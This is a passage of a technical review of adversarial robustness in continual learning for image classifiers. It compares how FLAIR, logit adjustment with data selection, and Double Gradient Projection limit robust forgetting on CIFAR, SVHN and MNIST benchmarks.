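Their evidence is the average cosine between the gradients of a network trained in stages and those of a network adversarially trained on all classes at once, which was higher with the larger buffer. But two robust networks can have different gradients without either set being misleading. If the gradients were badly masked, AutoAttack should succeed far more often than PGD. The accuracy of plain adversarial training was only slightly lower under AutoAttack than under PGD: 16.94% versus 17.86% with 200 stored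 images, and 26.69% versus 27.28% with 5,120.

The *Supplementary Materials* contain a better sign of masking. They report tests with RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted class and no gradients. With 200 stored images, TRADES had a "defense success rate" of 7.55% against RayS. If that means robust accuracy, RayS was a much stronger attack than AutoAttack, which left 15.53%. With 5,120 stored images the order was reversed, at 17.90% under RayS and 16.18% under AutoAttack. This fits the idea that small buffers cause masking, but it is one comparison on one dataset.

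Larger buffers improve robustness in all these experiments, but this doesn't isolate the effect of memorisation, because larger buffers also reduce class imbalance and constrain the gradients at more old images. A direct test would compare the slope at stored images with the slope at other training images from the same classes. The network saw both equally often when it first learned those classes, so a difference at the end of training would have to come from the buffer.

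### Two remedies for two problems

Mi and colleagues built a method with one part for the competition between classes and one for the buffer. The first part subtracts a number from each logit before computing the training loss:

v_i = −log(n_i / (n_1 + … + n_K)) − α_i

Here n_i is the number of training images of class i and α_i is an adjustable constant. Ignoring α_i, the adjustment lowers the logit of an old class with 25 images by log 200, or 5.3, relative to that of a new class with 5,000. For the attacked truck, this changes the aeroplane's probability in the training loss from 0.60 to about 0.007, so the update barely pushes the aeroplane logit down. For a stored aeroplane, the adjustment raises the probabilities of the new classes, so training pushes their logits down harder. Because the network has outputs for all ten classes from the start, an optional step gives the classes it hasn't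 been trained on yet the average adjustment of those it has.

The second part chooses which images to store. Training already runs a ten-step attack on every image, so the method counts the steps at which the model misclassifies the image. It then fills the buffer at random from the images with a count below five. This requires no extra gradient computations and keeps out images close to the decision boundary.

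The main paper and the *Supplementary Materials* between them test the parts separately, using TRADES on split CIFAR-10 with 200 stored images:

| Training | Clean, ten classes | Attacked, ten classes | Attacked, task known |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES with a buffer | 22.42% | 15.72% | 51.33% |
| With logit adjustment | 37.88% | 18.58% | 53.64% |
| With data selection | 18.21% | 15.50% | 59.50% |
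| With both | 37.45% | 19.81% | 55.71% |
| With both, and unseen classes adjusted | 43.34% | 19.85% | 59.41% |

Logit adjustment helps mainly when all ten classes compete, while data selection helps only when the model knows the task, where it adds 8 points. This suggests that new classes crowd out old ones and that, separately, the network becomes worse at defending the distinctions it learned earlier. The results don't fit this pattern perfectly, since adding logit adjustment to data selection lowers the last column from 59.50% to 55.71%. They also vary a good deal between runs, and the clean accuracy of 22.42% has a standard deviation of 7.11 points over three runs.

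Data selection may work because it keeps images that the network can't learn out of a tiny buffer, which is a simpler reason than the one Mi and colleagues give. Raising the threshold from five to ten excludes only images that the model gets wrong at all ten steps, yet it gave 59.88% with the task known, as good as the stricter rule.

With plain adversarial training as its base, the full method raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 16.94% to 18.16% with 200 stored images and from 26.69% to 30.49% with 5,120. With TRADES as the base, accuracy rose from 15.53% to 18.35% with 200 images and from 16.18% to 21.98% with 5,120. Despite these gains, the models remain far below the 50.93% that the network trained on all the classes at once reached under PGD. The largest reduction in robust forgetting that Mi and colleagues report for a ResNet, 34.17 points, came with a rise of only 4.13 points in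 final robust accuracy. Much of the reduction must therefore come from lower peak robust accuracy, which fell on average from about 68% to about 44%. The clean accuracies are less certain, because the main paper gives 35.68% for the full method with plain adversarial training and 200 images, while the supplement gives 47.70%.

### Steepness as a result of forgetting

If competition between old and new classes causes most of the damage, then the lost margin both steepens the loss and makes the model vulnerable, and the steeper loss is not the cause of the vulnerability.

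The clearest example in the results of Mi and colleagues is TRADES with 5,120 stored images. When the model had to choose among all ten classes, it got 20.36% of clean images right and 16.30% under attack, little better than if it had kept only the last two classes. When it was given the task, it got 88.48% right, and 64.36% under attack. The network that saw all classes at once, with plain adversarial training, reached 94.80% and 74.63%. Most of the knowledge needed to tell an aeroplane from a car, and to withstand many attacks on that distinction, was still in the network, but the outputs for newer classes overrode it.

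This model confidently assigned most old images to the wrong class, so the ten-class cross-entropy around them would probably have been steep. Someone measuring only that slope would have concluded that the network had lost its flatness.

But this can't be the whole explanation. With the same buffer, a model trained with plain adversarial training classified more old images correctly when told the task (91.24%) but withstood attacks on fewer (56.59%). It could still label most old images but had lost some of its robustness. How much each process contributes probably depends on the training method and the size of the buffer.

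### Tests that would separate the causes

*Exploring Cross-Stage Adversarial Transferability in Class-Incremental Continual Learning* (2025) describes research into why robustness degrades as still at an early stage. Telling the model which task an input belongs to is only a partial test, because it rules out the new classes as predictions but doesn't show whether robustness fell because the logit gap shrank or because the gradient grew. Neither Cho and colleagues nor Mi and colleagues reported the measurements needed to distinguish these causes.

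A researcher can remove the effect of lost labels by measuring slope and curvature only at old images that the model still classifies correctly. The researcher would have to measure the earlier and later models at the same images, because those still classified correctly are mostly the ones that had the largest margins to begin with. Comparing their average slope with the earlier average over all images would make the loss look flatter than it is. Even for correctly classified images, lower confidence raises the slope of the cross-entropy, so the researcher would also need to measure the logits.

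The Jacobian of the logits can distinguish a loss of margin from an increase in sensitivity to the input. Suppose an old image starts with a logit gap of 4 and the gradient of that gap has length 2, which puts the decision boundary at a distance of about 2. After the new task, the distance has fallen to 1. If the gap is now 2 and its gradient still has length 2, the image has lost margin. If the gap is still 4 and its gradient now has length 4, the network has become more sensitive to its input. The comparison should use the gap between the image's class and another class from the same task, because the earlier model had not learned the newer classes.

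A test that needs less compute is to add the same constant to the logits of all the old classes and attack the model again. This doesn't change the gradient of any logit, so any robustness that returns on old images was lost only because new classes were outscoring old ones. Accuracy on the new classes will fall as the constant grows, so it has to be reported along with robustness on the old images.

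Refitting only the last layer would show whether changes in the earlier layers have made the network less robust on the old classes. The researcher freezes the rest of the network after the final task, trains a new last layer on the old classes, and does the same with the copy saved just after those classes were learned. Both refits can use all the old training images, even if the method under study could keep only a few, because the aim is to find out what the frozen layers still contain. If the two refitted networks are equally robust, the earlier layers still provide the features needed for robustness, and the damage is in the output layer. If they are equally accurate on clean images but the later one is easier to attack, the earlier layers have come to amplify small changes in the image, and a method that preserves the old outputs only on clean images would not prevent that.

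## Methods that try to keep the loss flat across tasks

Cho and colleagues designed a training method, FLAIR, to prevent the decline in flatness they describe. One part trains the model on new classes without lowering the logits for old classes. Another trains it to match the previous model's outputs, and a third trains it to match how those outputs change under attack. Only the third part targets flatness, so FLAIR could outperform other methods for reasons unrelated to flatness. Ru and colleagues try to preserve the old gradients by restricting how training can change the weights.

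### Learning new classes without lowering old logits

Training on attacked images of new classes sharply lowers the logits for old classes, while distillation is meant to keep them unchanged. Cho and colleagues attribute the failure of ARD, RSLAD and AdaAD to this conflict; all three lead to roughly as much forgetting as plain adversarial training.

FLAIR avoids the conflict by treating each class as a separate yes-or-no decision. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns a single logit into a probability. If the target is q (1 for yes, 0 for no), the binary cross-entropy is

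BCE(z, q) = −q log σ(z) − (1 − q) log(1 − σ(z))

The derivative of this loss with respect to z is σ(z) − q, which doesn't depend on any other logit. During the task with ships and trucks, FLAIR sums the loss over the ship and truck logits only. Training on an attacked truck image then raises the truck logit and lowers the ship logit, but has no direct effect on the aeroplane logit.

The aeroplane logit can still change because all the classes share the earlier layers. The distillation part of FLAIR limits this change by running the attacked image through a frozen copy of the previous model and using the sigmoids of that model's logits for the old classes as targets.

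LwF-MC also separates the logits but distils on clean images. FLAIR without its flatness term is therefore close to a version of LwF-MC that distils on attacked images. On split CIFAR-10 without a buffer, both have a clean accuracy of 40.24%. Under AutoAttack, LwF-MC has an accuracy of 14.77% and the reduced FLAIR 15.84%. Plain adversarial training scores 16.27%, though almost all of that comes from the last two classes.

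A drawback of separating the logits is that, without a buffer, no loss directly compares a truck's truck logit with its aeroplane logit, although the two compete at test time. Distillation only holds the aeroplane logit near the old model's value, and the old model was not trained on trucks. A buffer helps because a stored aeroplane has a target of 0 for both new classes, ship and truck, so training lowers those logits on old images.

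### Matching the response to an attack

The third part of FLAIR is flatness-preserving distillation (FPD). Let f_t be the model in training, f_{t−1} the frozen previous model and δ the attack on an image x. For the logit of one old class, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

f_t(x + δ) ≈ f_t(x) + ∇f_t(x)ᵀδ + ½ δᵀH_tδ

where H_t is now the Hessian of that logit. Subtracting the clean output leaves the model's response to the attack:

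Δf_t = f_t(x + δ) − f_t(x) ≈ ∇f_t(x)ᵀδ + ½ δᵀH_tδ

The previous model's response to the same δ has the same form, so the two responses differ by

Δf_t − Δf_{t−1} ≈ (∇f_t − ∇f_{t−1})ᵀδ + ½ δᵀ(H_t − H_{t−1})δ

If the gradients and Hessians of the two models agree, the right-hand side is zero. Computing them for every image would be expensive, but the left-hand side needs only the models' outputs. FPD therefore penalises a distance D between the two responses, over the old classes only:

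L_FPD = D(Δf_t, Δf_{t−1})

Suppose an attack on an image of a truck raises the old model's aeroplane logit from −2.0 to −1.7, a response of 0.3. If the same attack raises the new model's aeroplane logit from −2.4 to −0.4, a response of 2.0, FPD penalises the difference between the two responses. If the new model's logit instead rose from −3.0 to −2.7, FPD would add no penalty, because the response is again 0.3. Both logits would still be 1.0 lower than the old model's, and the ordinary distillation term has to correct that.

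Training on a new task starts from a copy of the previous model. For each batch, the trainer

1. attacks the images with ten steps of PGD against the current model;
2. runs the clean and attacked images through both the current model and the frozen one;
3. adds up the binary cross-entropy on the new logits, 0.5 times the distillation loss and 2 times FPD, and updates the weights.

The first task has no earlier model to copy, so training on it uses only the binary cross-entropy. FPD adds little computation. Training already requires the attack, which takes ten gradients, and the frozen model's outputs on the attacked images, so FPD adds only a forward pass of the clean images through both models and a backward pass through one of them.

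### What a matched response guarantees

Driving the mismatch to zero doesn't necessarily drive the differences between the gradients and between the Hessians to zero, although Cho and colleagues argue in their preprint that it does. For one image and one logit, the mismatch is a single number, while the gradient has 3,072 entries and the Hessian about 4.7 million distinct ones. The gradient and Hessian terms can also cancel. With a single pixel and δ = 1, if the gradient has grown by 1 and the second derivative has fallen by 2, the mismatch is 1 − 1 = 0. An attack in the opposite direction, δ = −1, would give a mismatch of −2.

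A single δ also gives no information about changes in the gradient at right angles to it. This is less of a problem because the trainer recomputes δ against the current model. In the two-pixel example from the previous section, the weights of a logit gap went from (1, 0) to (1, 5). An attack that moves only the first pixel changes the gap by the same amount in both models. But an attack computed against the new model, with a limit of 0.1, moves both pixels, which lowers the new gap by 0.6 and the old gap by only 0.1. Attacks on the current model tend to find the directions in which it has become too sensitive. They can miss directions in which it has become less sensitive, but those changes don't help an attacker.

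The preprint has a test of this. Cho and colleagues trained models on split CIFAR-100 with a buffer of 2,000 images and varied the δ used in FPD:

| δ in FPD | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy | PGD accuracy divided by clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.18% | 10.62% | 31% |
| Gaussian noise | 36.30% | 11.68% | 32% |
| Uniform noise | 36.91% | 12.26% | 33% |
| PGD attack | 39.19% | 15.92% | 41% |

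Noise helped a little, and the attack helped at least three times as much. This roughly matches the derivation, since a random δ is almost perpendicular to any particular change in the gradient. Larger one-step attacks led to a smaller slope and curvature. The number of PGD steps made no difference to either.

There is another way to read FPD. Rearranging the mismatch gives

Δf_t − Δf_{t−1} = [f_t(x + δ) − f_{t−1}(x + δ)] − [f_t(x) − f_{t−1}(x)]

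The first bracket is the distillation error on the attacked image, and the second is the error on the clean image. FLAIR's distillation term already pushes the first towards zero. If it succeeds, FPD penalises only the second, which is ordinary distillation on clean images. A demanding control would replace FPD with clean-image distillation. If the result were as good, the benefit would come from copying the old model at two points per image, and the Taylor expansion would be one way of describing it.

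The perturbation test can't settle this. In the preprint, the distillation term compared the new model's output on the attacked image with the old model's output on the clean image. Only FPD used the old model's response to attacks, so the version with δ = 0 did not use that response at all.

#### The distance that FPD uses

For D, Cho and colleagues chose the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities. Responses must first be converted to probabilities, normally with softmax, which gives the same output if the same amount is added to every entry. If an attack changes the old model's aeroplane and car logits by (1, 0) and the new model's by (3, 2), the KL divergence between the softmaxes of these changes is zero.

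This matters when classes from different tasks compete. An attack may raise all the old logits together when it turns a truck into an aeroplane, or lower them all when it turns an aeroplane into a truck. A KL penalty based on softmax would not penalise a change in either response, so only the distillation term would limit it. FPD also doesn't limit how the truck logit responds to changes in an aeroplane image, because the old model had no truck logit to copy.

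In the preprint's comparison, the choice of distance made little difference to final robust accuracy under PGD, which was 15.80% with KL divergence, 15.57% with squared error and 16.01% with a modified KL divergence. The modified version led to the least forgetting (an R-BWT of −6.70, compared with −10.22 for squared error) but also to the poorest learning of each new task.

#### Copying a model outside its own classes

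Without a buffer, FPD tries to keep the loss flat around images of old classes using only images of new ones. Matching the response to δ on new images would be enough in a purely linear model, where that response is the same at every image. In a ReLU network, images of trucks and aeroplanes activate different sets of units, so matching the response around trucks constrains the response around aeroplanes only as far as they share units.

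The old model may also be steep around trucks, because adversarial training flattened its loss around the classes it was trained on, which did not include trucks. FPD trains the new model to match the old model's response, so it preserves flatness only where the old model was flat. If an attack on a truck raises the old model's aeroplane logit by 2, FPD penalises the new model if its aeroplane logit rises by less, although a smaller rise would make the truck harder to attack.

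Some of the preservation seems to carry over to old classes. Hessian Forgetting (HF) compares the old and new models on old test images. On split CIFAR-10 without a buffer, adding FPD lowered HF from 1.139 to 0.665. HF measures change rather than flatness, but the old model was trained to be flat at these images, so a smaller change suggests that more of that flatness was kept.

### How much FPD adds

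The same experiment shows how much robustness came with the lower HF:

| Split CIFAR-10, no buffer | Without FPD | With FPD |
|---|---|---|
| HF | 1.139 | 0.665 |
| Clean accuracy | 40.24% | 43.64% |
| PGD accuracy | 16.60% | 18.42% |
| AutoAttack accuracy | 15.84% | 17.02% |
| R-BWT | −28.41 | −22.09 |

FPD raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.18 points. The gain is probably not due to the random seed, because four runs of the full method scored between 16.88% and 17.31%. But clean accuracy rose more, by 3.40 points. The model classified more images correctly, while the share of those that withstood attack was 39% both with and without FPD. FPD cut the change in the Hessian by 42%, and in this experiment it mainly reduced ordinary forgetting.

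The perturbation test on split CIFAR-100 gives more support to the flatness explanation. FPD raised the share of recognised images that withstood PGD from 31% to 41%, so it improved robustness beyond what better recognition would explain. The experiments differ in dataset, buffer and distillation term, and any of these could account for the different outcomes.

#### The cost to new tasks

FPD also made the model worse at learning. In the preprint's ablation on split CIFAR-100, adding FPD to adversarial distillation lowered robust accuracy measured just after each task from 29.23% to 22.82%, while R-BWT improved from −20.50 to −7.68. Adding R-BWT to this accuracy gives a rough estimate of final robust accuracy on old tasks, which rose from 8.7% to 15.1%. About half of the improvement in R-BWT therefore came from higher final accuracy on old tasks, and the other half from lower accuracy just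 after learning them.

One likely reason for the cost is that the old model's response around new images is a poor thing to copy. The preprint had a partial remedy called logit adjustment distillation, a different technique from the logit adjustment of Mi and colleagues. It measures how far an attack moves the old model's features,

d = ‖h(x + δ) − h(x)‖²

and multiplies the features by exp(−βd) before computing the distillation targets. Here h is the part of the old model that produces the features, and β is an adjustable constant. The old model's opinion then counts for less where an attack can easily change it. This raised robust accuracy just after each task from 22.82% to 25.36%, and final robust accuracy from 15.92% to 16.59%. The AAAI version replaced it with the separated logits.

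#### FLAIR against other methods

Under AutoAttack, without a buffer, the AAAI version reports these accuracies:

| Training | Split CIFAR-10 | Split CIFAR-100 | Split SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 16.27% | 4.73% | 6.45% |
| LwF-MC | 14.77% | 6.54% | 3.20% |
| FLAIR | 17.02% | 8.59% | 15.96% |
| FLAIR with augmentation | 20.46% | 10.20% | 27.21% |

On split CIFAR-10, FLAIR still scores below 20%, the most a model could score by recognising only the last two classes, although FLAIR gives correct answers for more than two classes.

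FLAIR's result is more impressive on SVHN, where LwF-MC remembered the old digits but was very easy to attack. FLAIR recognised somewhat more clean images (65.16% against 58.02%) and withstood AutoAttack on five times as many. We would hope for this pattern from a method that preserves flatness, but the comparison changes the distillation and FPD together, so it doesn't separate their effects.

With a buffer of 2,000 images on split CIFAR-100, FLAIR scored 13.45% under AutoAttack, compared with 8.68% for TRADES, the strongest baseline, and 8.20% for adapted iCaRL. On split CIFAR-10, its lead over iCaRL was smaller, 27.65% to 25.87%. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes in ten tasks, FLAIR misclassified most images under attack, but its 6.49% was well above the best baseline's 3.58%.

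FLAIR's average gain of 5.99 points on split CIFAR-10, claimed in the preprint's abstract, is its lead over the mean of seven baselines. FLAIR beat the best of them, adapted iCaRL, by 0.60 points.

FLAIR doesn't score highest in every setting either. On split CIFAR-10, with the smaller network MobileNetV2 and a buffer of 2,000 images, adapted LUCIR scored 29.00% under AutoAttack, while FLAIR scored 27.32%, or 28.07% with augmentation. On the other two datasets, FLAIR beat every baseline with this network as well.

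### How much comes from augmentation

Cho and colleagues use the name FLAIR+ for FLAIR trained on images altered by RandAugment or AutoAugment, which apply combinations of edits such as rotations and colour changes. They add augmentation because adversarial training needs a lot of data, and a model that learns in stages has few or no images of the classes outside its current task. The augmentation is not directly related to the Taylor expansion or to the previous model's flatness.

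In the experiments without a buffer, augmentation raised FLAIR's AutoAttack accuracy by 3.44 points on split CIFAR-10, almost three times the gain from FPD, and by 11.25 points on SVHN. Forgetting got slightly worse on both datasets, so augmentation seems to have helped the model become more robust when it first learned each task.

A fair comparison has to give the other methods the same augmentation, and Cho and colleagues did this with a buffer of 2,000 images. The AutoAttack accuracies were:

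| Training | CIFAR-100, plain | CIFAR-100, augmented | CIFAR-10, plain | CIFAR-10, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted iCaRL | 8.20% | 13.61% | 25.87% | 26.55% |
| FLAIR | 13.45% | 14.43% | 27.65% | 30.06% |

On split CIFAR-100, augmentation raised iCaRL's score by 5.41 points and FLAIR's by 0.98, cutting FLAIR's lead from 5.25 points to 0.82. Augmented iCaRL even scored slightly higher than FLAIR without augmentation. If FLAIR's original lead came from preserving a flat loss, augmentation must either preserve it too or make up for its absence. Measuring GF and HF for augmented iCaRL would help to distinguish these two possibilities, and measuring the slope of the loss on old images would do so more directly.

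On split CIFAR-10, the lead grew instead, from 1.78 points to 3.51. On SVHN, FLAIR+ reached 40.10%, about 7 points ahead of the next best augmented method. So augmentation can't generally replace the rest of FLAIR.

With augmentation on split CIFAR-10, adapted LUCIR reached 29.81% under AutoAttack, nearly the same as FLAIR+ at 30.06%, but its R-BWT was much worse (−56.48 against −12.49). From these R-BWTs and the final PGD accuracies (31.09% for LUCIR and 33.35% for FLAIR+), we can infer that robust accuracy just after learning each old task averaged at least 70% for LUCIR and at most 54% for FLAIR+. LUCIR therefore gained more robustness on each task but lost most of it, while FLAIR+ gained less and kept most of it. Either method would suit someone who only needs a robust model after the last task, but FLAIR+ is the better choice for someone who wants a method that preserves what it has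 learned.

### Restricting how the weights may change

FPD penalises changes in the old model's response after they occur. Double Gradient Projection (DGP), by Ru and colleagues, instead removes in advance the parts of each weight update that would cause such changes. It builds on the two conditions from the previous section, one for preserving the old outputs and a stricter one for preserving the old gradients.

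After each task, DGP collects the inputs that a layer receives for a sample of training images, 100 in the CIFAR-100 experiments. Singular value decomposition finds the directions along which these inputs vary most, and DGP stores enough of them to account for nearly all of the inputs' squared size. It then does the same for the derivatives of the layer's inputs with respect to the pixels. If the columns of P are the stored directions, scaled to length 1 and mutually perpendicular, every later update uses

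∇_W L − PPᵀ∇_W L

in place of the ordinary gradient ∇_W L. For a unit with two inputs and one stored direction, (1, 0), a proposed change of (3, 5) becomes (0, 5).

That update preserves the old outputs but can still make the loss much steeper, as in the two-pixel example. Because the condition on the gradients rules out any change to the first layer, Ru and colleagues tried freezing that layer after the first task. The network then learned later tasks badly, so they gave each task its own first layer instead. The network therefore needs an image's task label before it can process the image, and in the CIFAR-100 experiments each task also has its own output layer. The network never has to choose between old and new classes, so DGP addresses only the part of the problem that remains when the task is known.

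#### A cheaper condition

The full matrix of derivatives has 3,072 rows for each CIFAR image. Ru and colleagues reduce it to one row by adding up the derivatives over all the pixels, so DGP preserves only the sum of the gradient's entries. If an output's gradient for a two-pixel image goes from (1, 1) to (6, −4), the sum is still 2, but the output has become much more sensitive. The sum is the output's response to brightening every pixel by the same amount, so DGP, like FPD, constrains one direction per image. FPD uses a direction that an attacker would choose, but uniform brightening has no particular relation to an attack.

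The constraint applies at every layer, which may be why it works better than this suggests. Ru and colleagues took the gradients of the outputs on first-task images just after the first task, and measured their cosine similarity to the same gradients after each later task. The similarity fell more slowly with DGP than with other methods. But cosine similarity doesn't depend on the gradients' length, so it can't show whether they stayed small.

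#### Results

Gradient Projection Memory (GPM), an earlier method that preserves only the outputs, is the natural comparison. The networks below were trained with a penalty on the slope of the loss. In permuted MNIST, each task shuffles the pixels of the digits differently, so it has new inputs but no new classes. AutoAttack could change each pixel by up to 20/255 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-100.

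| Method | MNIST, clean | MNIST, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 36.8% | 14.1% | 19.4% | 10.3% |
| EWC | 84.9% | 39.4% | 30.5% | 12.6% |
| GPM | 97.2% | 70.4% | 53.7% | 34.4% |
| DGP | 97.6% | 81.6% | 48.0% | 36.6% |

On permuted MNIST, preserving the gradients as well as the outputs raised robust accuracy by 11.2 points without lowering clean accuracy. This is perhaps the clearest evidence from any of these methods that old gradients matter for robustness, because clean accuracy was close to 100% either way.

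On split CIFAR-100 the gain was 2.2 points, and clean accuracy fell by 5.7. Ru and colleagues suspect that clean accuracy fell because the extra stored directions leave the network too little room to learn. But the ratio of AutoAttack accuracy to clean accuracy rose from 64% to 76%, whereas FPD left it unchanged on split CIFAR-10. Some of that rise could come from the drop in clean accuracy itself, since the images a weaker classifier still gets right tend to be those with the largest margins.

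These accuracies can't be compared with FLAIR's because the attack limit on CIFAR-100 is a quarter of the usual 8/255 and the network is given the task identity. Ru and colleagues chose smaller limits because, at the usual ones, every method they tried, including their own, lost much of its robustness after two or three new tasks.

Their results under other attacks need some caution. On permuted MNIST, a replay method called GEM scored 75.5% under PGD but 12.1% under AutoAttack, and a gap like this is a typical sign of gradient masking. On split CIFAR-100, all eight methods scored higher under a one-step attack than on clean images. DGP, for example, rose from 48.0% to 67.2%. Whatever caused the increase, these scores don't measure robustness.

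#### Memory

DGP uses memory to store directions, though it stores no old images. A layer with 2,048 inputs can have at most 2,048 directions, each with 2,048 numbers, which take up about 17 megabytes at 32-bit precision. For one of the fully connected layers in the CIFAR-100 network, that equals the size of the layer's own weights. Convolutional layers need much less, because each direction is only as long as one filter. When a layer reaches its maximum, DGP compresses the stored directions to make room for new tasks, which loses some protection.

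The number of separate first layers grows with the number of tasks. Each layer has about 200,000 weights in the MNIST network and 1,536 in the CIFAR-100 network. FLAIR stores one extra copy of the previous model, however many tasks there have been.

### Flat minima and pretrained models

Other recent work on incremental learning also aims for a flatter loss, but in weight space. *C-Flat++* (2025) adapts sharpness-aware minimisation to incremental learning. This technique trains a network to keep its loss low when the weights shift, but according to the paper's abstract, its simplest version can favour sharper minima in some settings. In *Random Amalgamation of Adapters for Flatter Loss Landscapes*, Deng, Xiang and Gui (2026) add small trainable modules, called adapters, to large pretrained models. They combine adapters at random during training so that the loss stays low over a wide region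 of weights.

A wide valley in weight space should reduce ordinary forgetting, because the weight changes for a new task then raise the loss on old tasks less, but it doesn't necessarily preserve flatness in input space. In the two-pixel example, the loss at the old image stays constant as the weights change, yet the logit gap becomes much more sensitive to the pixels. To prevent this, a method would have to keep the loss low on adversarially perturbed versions of old images as the weights change.

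Adapters might also help, because freezing most of a pretrained network leaves fewer weights that can change the old gradients. But FPD and gradient projection preserve the response a model already has, so a pretrained model that is easy to attack would first need adversarial training.

Some related methods address a different part of the problem. The logit adjustment and data selection in *Adversarial Robust Memory Based Continual Learner* include no term for the slope or curvature of the loss. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) studies models that face new kinds of attack over time instead of new classes.
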